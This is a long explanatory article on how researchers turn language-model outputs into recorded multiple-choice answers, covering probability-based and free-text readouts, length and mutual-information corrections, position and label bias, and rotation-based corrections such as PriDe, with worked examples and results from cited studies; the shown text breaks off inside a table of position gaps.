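# How evaluators read choices from language models: forced choice, top-one accuracy and graded free text

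## How a model's answer becomes a recorded choice

A large language model is a program that continues text. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, software picks a token using those probabilities, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. Researchers study what a model knows, prefers or judges by asking it questions, very often multiple-choice ones, and counting the answers. But the model's output is a list of probabilities or a passage of prose, and researchers can't count either until they apply a rule that turns it into a choice. The full procedure for getting a choice from a model is called a readout. It consists of the form of the question, the answers it allows and the rule for converting the output into a choice.

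In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) trace the difficulty to what they call the Key Problem. A model can express one idea in many ways, and the best automatic tools for telling whether two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models. Evaluators work around this by restricting answers to a fixed list that can be checked mechanically, by having a model grade the text, or by paying people to grade it. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used evaluation library, focus on multiple choice because it is the most common approach in the literature.

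An invented question shows how much the recorded answer can depend on the readout. What causes the seasons on Earth? (A) The changing distance from the Sun. (B) Sunspots. (C) The tilt of the Earth's axis. (D) Ocean currents. The correct answer is C. The numbers in the table are also invented, chosen so that the rules disagree as much as four options permit. The scores are natural logarithms of probabilities, so a score closer to zero means a more probable text.

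| Option | Probability of the label as first token | Summed log-probability of the option text | Average per token | Summed score minus the score after "Answer:" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, distance (6 tokens) | **0.30** | −7.2 | −1.2 | +7.2 |
| B, sunspots (2 tokens) | 0.08 | −6.4 | −3.2 | **+8.2** |
| C, tilt (7 tokens) | 0.22 | −7.7 | **−1.1** | +7.5 |
| D, currents (2 tokens) | 0.05 | **−5.0** | −2.5 | +5.1 |
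| Recorded choice | A | D | C | B |

### Comparing probabilities

In the readout that needs the least compute, the evaluator prints the four options, each with an option label (a letter, number or symbol) in front of it, ends the prompt with "Answer:" and runs the model for one step. Each label's first-token probability is the probability that the reply begins with that label. The evaluator records the label with the highest probability, here A. This is a forced choice because the model must pick one of the listed options and cannot decline.

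The probabilities of the four labels in the table add up to 0.65. The other 0.35 belongs to tokens such as "The" or "I" that could begin a sentence. An evaluator can divide each label's probability by 0.65 so that the four sum to one (A 0.46, C 0.34). This keeps the options in the same order but hides how much probability went to other tokens. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses both the raw and the rescaled probabilities and warns that neither gives the probability of the final answer line that a model writes after reasoning.

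Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, name two ways the first token can mislead evaluators. In misalignment, the most probable first token is not an option label. In misinterpretation, the token matches a label only in spelling, as in the reply "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. To fix this, they begin the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:", so that a label is the natural next token.

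Other readouts ignore the labels and score the option texts. In the version called cloze, the prompt holds only the question, and the evaluator appends each option in turn and computes how probable the model makes it. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(a | x) = log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log p(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

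where x is the prompt and a₁ to aₘ are the tokens of the option. There is also a hybrid, which Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, test beside the other two: the prompt lists the options without labels, and the evaluator still scores the full texts.

Every token adds a negative number to the sum, so short options start with an advantage, which is why "Ocean currents" scores highest in the second column. The usual correction divides each sum by the number of tokens, and C then scores highest. If the sum is divided by characters or bytes instead, the result no longer depends on how a particular model cuts words into tokens, but in this example A scores highest again (−0.21 per character, against −0.28 for C). Describing a method as "corrected for length" is therefore incomplete without the unit of length.

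A further correction adjusts for strings that are probable whatever the question. The evaluator subtracts the option's log-probability after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:" from its log-probability after the question. The difference is the pointwise mutual information, log [P(a | x) / P(a)], which measures how much the question raised the option's log-probability. In the example, "Sunspots" is so improbable after the neutral prompt that a question about the Earth and its seasons raises its log-probability more than any other option's, so B gets the highest score. The corrected score is not a probability either. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that converting it to one would require summing over every possible string, including rare ones whose probabilities models estimate badly.

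The choice of correction can determine whether a study finds an effect. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the web pages that individual people had visited and tested whether it gave the same answers as those people to general-knowledge questions. Agreement rose by 5 percentage points with the per-token average but did not rise with the mutual-information correction. Wigbels and colleagues attributed the apparent gain to a preference for generic option strings and used the mutual-information score as their main measure.

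### Reading what the model writes

The evaluator can also let the model reply and then look for the label. Suppose it writes: "A common belief is that distance from the Sun matters, but the answer is C." A rule that takes the first character records A. A search for the words "answer is" followed by a letter records C. A stricter search for "Answer: C" finds nothing, and the evaluator needs a policy for replies in which the search finds nothing. (The reply also explains some of the 0.30 on the label A in the table. Part of it belonged to the article.)

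*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same problem with a question about deserts whose correct answer is C. When the model could answer freely, it discussed rainfall and ended by suggesting that C was the most probable answer. The label probabilities gave A, the pattern search found no answer, and both a human reader and a model trained to extract answers recorded C. When the prompt required only a label, the model answered D, and all four methods recorded that wrong answer. A stricter format makes the answer easier to extract, but it can also change which answer the model gives.

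An evaluator can ask for a ranking of the options, a rating of each, or a probability for each instead of a single pick. For the seasons question, a model might rank the options C, A, D, B. It might rate both A and C at 6 out of 7, in which case the evaluator needs a rule for ties before recording a choice. Or it might state 50% for C, 40% for A and 5% for each of the others. The model writes these percentages as part of its reply, and they may differ from its token probabilities.

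A rating can be read from the model's written answer or from its token probabilities. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) uses the rating that GPT-4 wrote, but for GPT-3.5, whose interface returned token probabilities, it averages the points of the scale, weighted by probability. GPT-3.5 thus received finely graded scores and GPT-4 whole numbers, a difference that comes from how the ratings were read, not from the models. Evaluators long distrusted stated confidence because it tended to be too high and clustered on round numbers. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that this distrust is outdated. When the prompt warned against overconfidence and made the model argue both sides first, the subjectivity of the task affected the stated confidence of newer OpenAI models less than it affected a score built from token probabilities.

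Finally, in graded free text, the model is given no options and answers in its own words, and a person or another model scores or classifies the answer. Suppose the model answers the seasons question with "The Earth's axis is tilted, which warms each hemisphere by bringing it closer to the Sun." A grader who checks whether the reply names the reference answer, "the tilt of the Earth's axis", will mark it correct. A grader who has no reference and is told to judge whether the explanation is sound should mark it wrong, because the warming comes from the angle and duration of sunlight, not from being closer to the Sun. The graders can reach different verdicts even if both follow their instructions correctly.

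When a model grades free text, evaluators must also choose how to read the grader's answer. Hsiao's graders return True or False with a confidence from 0 to 100, while the older method Hsiao compares them with computes an average rating from the grader's token probabilities. Moving to free text therefore shifts some of the choices above from the model under test to the grader, which can also make mistakes.

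### What top-one accuracy keeps

Most benchmark scores are top-one accuracies. Top-one accuracy is the share of questions on which the option the model ranks first, or names, is the correct one. For N questions, with ĉᵢ the recorded choice on question i and aᵢ the correct answer, it is

accuracy = (1/N) × (number of questions with ĉᵢ = aᵢ).

Each question adds one or zero to the total, which discards much of the information in the model's output, including the margin. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) defines the margin as the gap between the top two option scores. By the per-token average in the table, C leads A by 0.1, but it would earn the same credit if it led by 3. Qian and colleagues note that during training, the probability of the right answer may climb for weeks without changing accuracy, until that answer overtakes the others. In their tests on small models, metrics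 that use the probability itself were more informative than plain accuracy, but accuracy became competitive as the models grew.

Top-one accuracy also ignores the model's second choice. If C is correct, a model that ranks C just behind A gets the same zero as a model that ranks C last. Some questions in the benchmark *MMDM* (2026) instead have a whole probability distribution as their reference. If the stated conditions imply a 70% chance of success, the model should put 0.7 on success and 0.3 on failure. Under top-one accuracy, putting 0.51 on success would earn full marks.

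Comparing label probabilities hides refusals because it always produces a letter, even when the model would have declined to answer in generated text. Generated text shows the refusal, but someone then has to classify it. Molfese and colleagues' annotators had a separate tag for replies without a valid answer, which covered refusals, replies that contradicted themselves, replies that paired one option's letter with another option's text, irrelevant replies, and replies that ran out of space. The accuracy formula counts all of these as errors, just like a confident wrong answer.

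### Why evaluators read label probabilities, and why many no longer can

The convention of scoring options by probability comes from earlier models. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, note that older classification models had a final layer that could only distribute probability over the available options. Early general-purpose models such as GPT-3 could write freely, but they followed instructions so poorly that their text was hard to interpret. Ranking the options gave evaluators something they could score. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, ranked option texts by probability per token. On three datasets it instead divided each option's probability by its unconditional probability, because that raised the score on the development questions. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020)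 introduced MMLU, a test of 57 subjects that became a standard benchmark. Its original code also read token probabilities.

Models trained to follow instructions can state their choice in words, but Wang and colleagues show that the stated choice often differs from the label the model ranks as most probable. Evaluators still read probabilities because a single step takes much less compute than a full reply, and because some models still cannot follow instructions, such as those that Wigbels and colleagues trained on raw web text.

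The other constraint is access to token probabilities. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that its benchmark suite switched from token probabilities to generated letters because many commercial interfaces, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, did not provide the probabilities. Hsiao's survey of interfaces, which runs to March 2026, shows access shrinking further. Claude models have never returned token probabilities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens, but 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro return none. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also returned 20, and GPT-5 returned none. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return five in some configurations, which is too few for a question with ten options.

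*Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists interfaces from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba whose documentation still offers token probabilities, but a given model behind an interface may not return them. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained usable probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, while the other closed services it tried rejected the request or answered without them. Without probabilities, an evaluator can still ask the same question many times and count the replies, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests, but this costs much more.

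Many evaluators mix scoring methods. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores models with downloadable weights by the likelihood they assign to the text of each option, and closed models by what they write. Any gap between the two groups is therefore partly due to the difference in scoring method, and the size of that effect can't be determined from the scores alone.

### Questions with a key and questions without one

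The seasons question has a key, an answer fixed in advance as correct. An evaluator can use the key to mark the model, but not straightforwardly to mark the readout. A readout may score higher because it comes closer to what the model knows, or because it happens to favour the positions where the correct options appear. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) could check automatic refusal detectors against human annotators. They had no such standard for multiple-choice scoring, so they could only compare the scoring rules with one another.

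Questions of value or preference lack even the first kind of key. An evaluator can't look up whether a doctor should lie to spare a patient distress, so top-one accuracy is undefined, and the evaluator can test only whether different readouts agree. Agreement is weaker evidence than a key would be, because two readouts that both favour the first option listed will agree very well.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of reading answers from models imitating particular respondents in political surveys. Three used token probabilities. Three restricted the output to the valid options and asked for a pick, reasoning followed by a pick, or a stated distribution. Two let the model write freely and then had it classify its own text. The models' answers were scored against those of the real respondents. On three election surveys, the restricted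 pick beat first-token probabilities by 0.15 to 0.24 on a zero-to-one accuracy measure that weights every answer category equally. These scores measure how well a model predicts a German voter, not which party, if any, the model itself would favour.

### What may carry over from one readout to another

Two readouts applied to the same models and questions can agree or differ on the scores, the ranking of models, and the answers to individual items. If every recorded answer is the same, the scores and ranking must be the same too, but matching scores or rankings don't guarantee matching answers. For example, two readouts can each mark 60 of a model's 100 answers correct, with only 20 questions that both mark correct. A ranking stays the same if every model's score falls by ten points, but a one-point shift can reverse the order of two models with close scores.

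The scoring method can determine whether a model appears to get better or worse. Abbas and colleagues compressed a 1.7-billion-parameter model to four-bit precision and tested it on 2,000 questions before and after. Its accuracy rose by 9.8 points when they averaged the token scores in each option's text, barely changed when they summed them, and fell by 13.6 points when they compared the scores of the option letters instead. Models this small often do poorly with lettered formats, so the discrepancy may differ in size for larger models.

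The ranking of models can also change with the setup. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of MMLU; Biderman and colleagues, citing the comparison, note that the scores differed widely and the order of the models changed. Qian and colleagues found that two setups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.6 (−1 would be a complete reversal). Those setups also differed in how they rescaled and averaged the tasks, so the reversal can't be attributed to the readout alone.

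How much of this matters depends on the claim. A developer choosing between two models needs only their ranking to hold. Someone who reports that a model would lie to the patient needs the answer to a single item to hold, which is the strictest of the three requirements, and that item has no answer key.

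## How a preference for position changes each score

If a model tends to pick the first option in a list, the effect on its score depends on where the correct options appear and how strongly the model leans towards one answer. Two invented examples make both effects easy to calculate. They use simple rules for how position affects an answer, so they show how scores respond to a position bias of a given size. Measuring the bias in real models requires experiments.

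### A biased guesser and a fair one

Model A knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a four-option test. On the rest it guesses, taking the first slot with probability 0.7 and each of the other slots with probability 0.1. Model B knows 65% of the answers and guesses evenly. If the correct option always stands first, the two accuracies are

A: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 88%

B: 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 73.75%

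If the correct options are instead spread evenly over the four slots, A guesses correctly a quarter of the time and its accuracy drops to 70%, while B still scores 73.75%. A answers fewer questions without guessing, yet it beats B by 14 points on the earlier version of the test. On this version it trails B by almost 4, although the questions and options are identical.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice benchmarks, explains why a balanced key has this effect. If a model chooses without using the content of the options, its accuracy with the key in slot j is the rate at which it picks slot j. Those rates sum to one, so with four slots they average 25%, however uneven the guessing. We can also use the sum of the accuracies to estimate the share of questions A can answer from their content. A scores 88% with the key in the first slot and 64%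 with it in each of the other three, for a total of 2.80. A model that can answer a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest should total 4k + (1 − k), or 1 + 3k, so k is 0.60.

Most tests lie between these two extremes. If the correct option comes first in a share s of the questions, A scores 0.64 + 0.24s and overtakes B once s passes 41%. Random placement rarely produces a share that high, but on a test of 100 questions s typically differs from 25% by about 4 percentage points, which moves A's score by about one point. The shift could be much larger on a home-made test. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, point out that someone who always lists the correct option first could see a very different accuracy from the published one for the same model.

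### Position gap, recall spread and flip rate

To measure A's preference, an evaluator can put the correct option in the same slot on every question, run the whole test, and repeat this for each slot. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, do this with MMLU and report the highest accuracy minus the lowest. This is the position gap. With Accⱼ for the accuracy when every key is in slot j,

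position gap = max Accⱼ − min Accⱼ = 0.88 − 0.64 = 24 points for A.

The recall spread uses all K slots rather than the two extremes. It is the standard deviation of the same accuracies:

recall spread = √[(1/K) × Σⱼ (Accⱼ − mean)²] = √[(0.18² + 3 × 0.06²) / 4] = 10.4 points for A.

Dividing by K − 1 instead of K would give 12.0, so a paper should state which formula it uses.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure as RStd in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They calculated it from a single run, in which each letter is the key for a different set of questions, so accuracy can vary between letters even without position bias. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) asked models to score each option on its own, so the options had no order. GPT-4.1 mini still got only 77.4% of the questions with key D right, against at least 83.5% for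 each of the other letters. Much of the shortfall came from answers such as "all of the above", which make no sense in isolation and are nearly always listed last. Without them, the figure for D rose to 82.6%. Putting each question's key in every position avoids the problem, because each accuracy then comes from the same questions.

The flip rate needs no key at all. The evaluator asks each question under all K cyclic rotations, shifting the list one place at a time (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), and checks whether the model keeps choosing the same content:

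flip rate = (1/N) × (number of questions on which the chosen content changes).

Suppose A and B make a fresh guess each time. B picks the same content all four times with probability 4 × (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 64, so it flips on almost every question it doesn't know. For A, the probability is 4 × 0.7 × 0.1³, or about 1 in 357.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, key always first | 88% | 73.75% |
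| Accuracy, key always in any other single slot | 64% | 73.75% |
| Accuracy, balanced key | 70% | 73.75% |
| Position gap | 24 points | 0 |
| Recall spread | 10.4 points | 0 |
| Flip rate | 39.9% | 34.5% |

B changes its answer on a third of the test, yet its recall is perfectly flat because its changing answers favour no slot. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove how the measures are related. A question on which the model never changes its choice is either right at every key position or wrong at every one, so it adds the same amount to each Accⱼ. Only the flipping questions can make the accuracies uneven. If hⱼ is the accuracy on those questions when the key is in slot j, then

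recall spread = flip rate × standard deviation of hⱼ.

The standard deviation is 0.399 × 0.261 = 0.104 for A and zero for B. The position gap is likewise the flip rate times the range of hⱼ, so it can never exceed the flip rate, but a high flip rate does not mean the gap is large. When Hanna and Feng told Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering MMLU questions, the recall spread fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, while the flip rate hardly changed (54.7% and 53.3%), so an evaluator who looked only at the recall spread would have thought the problem almost solved.

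Accuracy also limits the flip rate. A question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its K rotations, so the flip rate can't exceed K × (1 − accuracy), with accuracy averaged over the rotations. At 95% accuracy on four-option questions, at most 20% can flip. Strong models are therefore stable partly because their high accuracy leaves few questions that can flip.

Papers also define "flip rate" differently. Khan and colleagues use it to mean the share of pairs of orders that give different answers. By that definition, the flip rate across pairs of rotations would be 33.6% for A and 26.3% for B.

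### When position overrules a real preference

So far we have assumed that a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses. A model may also lean towards an answer without being sure of it. We can measure this with the log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. The log-odds are 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2.2 when p is 0.9. Suppose a question has two options, and position adds 2 to an option's log-odds when it is listed first and subtracts 2 when it is listed second.

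In one example, the model would choose an option with probability 0.9 if position had no effect. The option's log-odds change from 2.20 to 4.20 in the first slot and 0.20 in the second, giving probabilities of 0.985 and 0.549. The table also shows an example with a weaker preference, where the starting probability is 0.7.

| True preference | Option stands first | Option stands second | Average of the two probabilities | Average of the two log-odds, as a probability |
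|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.985 | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.945 | 0.240 | 0.593 | 0.7 |

A model with a true preference of 0.9 for an option picks it in both orders, though only narrowly. At 0.7, the model picks whichever option comes first. A bias of this size has the same effect at every true preference between 0.12 and 0.88.

Balancing the answer key keeps position bias from inflating the score, but it doesn't recover the correct answers that the bias overrides. Suppose that, without position bias, a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 on every two-option question. Its top-one accuracy would be 100%. If a bias toward the first option is strong enough to decide every answer, accuracy is 100% when the correct option is always first, zero when it is always second, and 50% when the key is balanced. To recover the lost answers, the evaluator has to ask each question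 in both orders and combine the results.

In real models, too, flips are most common on close questions. Ok and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest label probabilities with the options in one order, then checked which questions flipped when the options were rotated. A flipping question had a smaller gap than a stable one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Khan and colleagues warn that such a relation is partly built in, because a small push is enough to change a close answer and the gap comes from the same model runs as the flips. Ok and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on questions with more than two options, leaving out the answer from which they had measured the gap, and the figure was still 82%.

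### What averaging over rotations recovers

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) test whether models revise their beliefs correctly as evidence arrives, such as beliefs about a coin's bias after each flip. They need the whole probability distribution, not just the top option, so they ask every K-option question in all K rotations of its options and average the probabilities for each option. They prove that this cancels position bias if each slot adds a fixed amount to the probability of whichever option is in it.

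Let p(oᵢ) be the probability that the model would give option i without any position effect, and let δₗ be the amount that slot l adds, which may be negative. When option i stands in slot l, the evaluator observes

p(oᵢ) + δₗ.

In any one order, the observed probabilities of all the options sum to one. So do the p(oᵢ). The δₗ must therefore sum to zero. Over the K rotations, option i visits every slot exactly once, so its average is

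(1/K) × Σₗ [p(oᵢ) + δₗ] = p(oᵢ) + (1/K) × Σₗ δₗ = p(oᵢ).

The method takes K runs, whereas trying every order would take 24 for four options and 120 for five. It also estimates the bias δₗ, which equals the average probability in slot l minus 1/K.

The proof is correct, but its assumption fails in the two-option example. There the average for a true preference of 0.9 is 0.767, because the same shift in log-odds raises the probability by 0.085 in the good slot and lowers it by 0.351 in the bad one. The method would estimate the slot's effect as 0.218 on that question and 0.353 on the 0.7 question, although the bias is the same in both. Adding a fixed amount to the probability is also impossible for confident answers, because 0.9 plus 0.218 is more than 1.

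With two options, as in the coin test, a log-odds bias always pulls the average towards 0.5 but never past it. Samanta and colleagues report that smaller models often stayed too close to the middle and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. If position acts on the log-odds, averaging could account for some of the smaller models' closeness to the middle, but not for the larger models' overshooting. Zheng and colleagues found that averaging over rotations flattened the distributions, and suggested that the rotated prompts acted like a panel of experts with moderate joint opinions. A log-odds bias would flatten the distributions even without this effect.

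Averaging log-probabilities over rotations of the options removes a log-odds bias. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that the score of option i in slot l is cᵢ + bₗ, where cᵢ comes from the content and bₗ from the slot. In each rotation, the option's log-probability is cᵢ + bₗ minus a constant that all the options share. Averaging over the rotations gives every option the same slot term and the same constant, so only the differences between the cᵢ remain. Rescaling then recovers the unbiased probabilities exactly, as in the last column of the table. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the same method, summing the log-probabilities of the letters over four rotations before taking the top option.

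Averaging over rotations corrects for position only approximately. If each score were the sum of a content effect and a slot effect, the averaged result would be the same whether the evaluator started from the original list or its reverse. In tests with 20 options, Zhang and colleagues found that reversing the starting list still changed the answer on 14% of items in one task and 18% in another. They point out that rotation moves every option through every slot but keeps most neighbours next to each other, and the way a model processes an option depends on the options around it.

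Rotation can even produce the wrong winner when the evaluator averages plain probabilities. Suppose a model's true preferences are 0.45 for X, 0.50 for Y and 0.05 for Z, and that the three slots multiply an option's weight by 9, 3 and 1 before the model rescales the weights to sum to one. X comes before Y in the rotations XYZ and ZXY and gets the higher probability in both, while Y wins only in YZX. The averages are 0.466 for X and 0.456 for Y, so the evaluator records X. Averaging the log-probabilities correctly puts Y ahead, and so does averaging the plain probabilities over all six orders (0.477 for Y, 0.446 for X).

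Some evaluators use only two orders, the original list and its reverse, and multiply each option's two probabilities. Ok and colleagues show that, in a four-option list, this cancels a steady drift in preference from the first slot to the last. It doesn't cancel a preference for the outer slots over the inner ones, because reversal swaps the outer slots with each other. It only partly cancels a preference for the first slot alone, leaving a preference for both ends.

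### Averaging or voting

Evaluators who have no access to probabilities can record one answer per rotation and take the majority. Hanna and Feng did this because they lacked the full probabilities. But a vote ignores how strongly the model preferred each answer. For the true preference of 0.7 above, the two orders give one vote each, and the vote is a tie. The averaged probability of 0.593 still picks the right option. (In the three-option example, the vote goes to X by two to one, so there it shares the error of the plain average.)

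Evaluators also need a rule for breaking ties, and choosing the option listed first would bring back the position bias. Khan and colleagues break ties by average probability. Hanna and Feng use a fixed rule based on the content of the tied options, not their letters.

The choice between these methods seems to affect stability more than accuracy. Khan and colleagues compared them on two small Qwen models, using four rotations of the answer list. With the weights compressed to four bits, accuracy differed by at most half a point, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. To test stability, they repeated the procedure with the reversed list and its rotations. For the smaller model, the combined answer changed on 33% of questions with voting, 31% with averaged probabilities and 27% with averaged log-probabilities.

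A stable answer may still be wrong. If the evaluator always takes the vote over the same set of orders, the result cannot depend on which order came first, so the flip rate is zero whatever the model knows. When Ok and colleagues multiplied the probabilities from each order and its reverse, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

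### Which scores are most exposed

Position affects top-one accuracy the most when the score comes from a single order, the questions are close and the key is unbalanced. Position can then decide many of the answers, and they all shift the score in the same direction. On questions where the model is confident, position affects top-one accuracy less than a score based on the probabilities. The preference of 0.9 earns full marks in both orders, even though its probability changes from 0.985 to 0.549.

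If a model writes its answer without seeing any options, their order can't affect the answer, but it may still affect the grading. Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini answer MMLU questions in free text and then match each answer to the printed options. When they kept the answers fixed and rotated only the options shown at the matching stage, the recorded choice changed on 12.6% of questions. These changes disappeared when they replaced the grader with a program that compared the wording and meaning of the texts. However, the program often failed to find the option that the answer meant, and accuracy fell from 82% to 47%.

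## Experiments that reorder the options

To measure how strongly position affects models' answers, researchers change only the order of a question's options or the labels in front of them. If the recorded answer then changes, the cause is the order, the labels or randomness in the model's replies.

### Early results on order

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five sets of questions with three to five options. For each question, they used the answer key to pick the orders that helped and hurt the model most. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4 scored 92.3% with the original order, 97.3% with the most helpful orders and 84.2% with the least helpful. On abstract algebra, its score ranged from 27% to 80%. InstructGPT's range on the logic puzzles was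 74 points, and adding five example questions with their answers to the prompt did not narrow it.

These ranges are much wider than position gaps would be, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka could choose a different order for each question. Their range counts every question that a model gets right in some orders and wrong in others, even if the changes favour no slot. On three-option questions, a model that guessed uniformly at random, independently in each of the six orders, would have a range of 91 points without any position bias.

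Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that position decides the answer when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options. They had each model rank the options, then moved only its top two, usually to places far apart in the list. This reproduced 20% to 72% of the original range. When they kept the top two side by side and reordered everything else, only 1% to 38% of the range remained. They also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions whose answers flipped. That figure is hard to interpret because they do not report how often the models answered yes for the other questions.

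### Label bias and position bias

In an ordinary list of options, A always comes first, so a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for the first position. Zheng and colleagues objected that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had not separated the two preferences, and tried to do so with 20 models.

They began by moving every correct answer in MMLU to the same position. Llama-30B scored 68.2% when the correct answer was at A and 41.2% when it was at D. GPT-3.5-turbo did best at C (74.2%) and worst at D (60.9%), while Falcon-40B-Instruct did best at D (69.1%) and worst at A (38.3%). Because the models favoured different positions, the bias could change their ranking. GPT-3.5-turbo led Llama-30B by 14 points in the original order but trailed it by 3 points when every correct answer was at A.

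Zheng and colleagues then shuffled the labels, so that a list might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Because each label could now appear anywhere, any remaining imbalance between the labels had to come from the labels themselves. GPT-3.5-turbo's recall spread on MMLU hardly changed, from 5.5 points to 5.1. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option. They concluded that label bias was the main cause and that position bias was weaker and less regular.

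The shuffling test is cleaner than the label-removal test because the model still answers with a letter. Removing the labels also changes how the answer is read. GPT-3.5-turbo had to write a whole option instead of one letter, and for the other 19 models Zheng and colleagues switched from letter probabilities to the length-adjusted likelihood of each option's text. Some of the improvement may come from that switch. Position bias remained substantial in several models, including Llama-30B and Falcon-40B. In Llama 2 70B, the recall spread on MMLU rose slightly without labels, possibly because its two biases had been partly cancelling each other.

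Simpler fixes did little to reduce GPT-3.5-turbo's recall spread, which was 3.8 with numbers as labels, 6.8 with lower-case letters, 6.1 when the prompt warned that the options were in random order, and 4.5 when the model reasoned before answering.

### How PriDe corrects for a preferred label

Zheng and colleagues' own remedy, PriDe (short for "debiasing with prior estimation"), treats the model's preference for each label as a multiplier. If option j stands at label i, the method assumes that

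P(label i) = prior(i) × belief(option j) / Z

where belief(option j) is the probability the model would give that option without bias, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Because labels and slots go together in an ordinary list, the prior absorbs both label bias and position bias.

To estimate the prior, the evaluator takes a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and asks each one in all n rotations. For each label, the evaluator averages the logarithm of its probability over the rotations:

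average log P(label i) = log prior(i) + (1/n) × Σⱼ log belief(option j) + constant.

Each label appears with every option exactly once, so the middle term is the same for all labels and the averages differ only by the log priors. Exponentiating the averages and rescaling them to sum to one gives the prior for that question. The evaluator averages these priors over the sample to get one global prior. The evaluator then runs each remaining question only once, divides each label's probability by its global prior, and records the label with the highest result.

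For the question about the seasons, the rescaled label probabilities were 0.46 for A, 0.12 for B, 0.34 for C and 0.08 for D. If the global prior were 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, dividing each probability by its prior and rescaling would give 0.30, 0.12, 0.44 and 0.14, so the recorded answer would change from A to C.

With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe needs 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 runs per question, compared with 4 for full rotation. Averaged over the 20 models, it reduced the recall spread more than rotation did when both were limited to few runs. The estimated prior was stable whether the sample was 2% or 20% of the test. A prior estimated in one field also worked in others, though accuracy could drop slightly when the fields were very different. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, usually replacing them with the model's second choice.

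PriDe needs fewer runs because it assumes that one prior fits every question. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka thought that the favoured placement varied from question to question, and a global prior can't correct for that. PriDe also needs label probabilities. GPT-3.5-turbo did not return any, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them by sampling 100 replies to each prompt. At 1.15 runs per question, that comes to 115 replies. Wang and colleagues add that this line of work examined only first-token readings, so it did not show whether the answers that models write out have the same bias.

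### Are large models robust?

Li and colleagues measured position gaps in newer models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. They ran all of MMLU with four prompts, which had the model answer directly or reason first, with or without five worked examples. They repeated the test with the instruction "Let's think step by step" on 1,425 questions in each of four other languages. The labels always ran from A to D, so the gaps combine label bias and position bias.

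| Position gap in points | Direct | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
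| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
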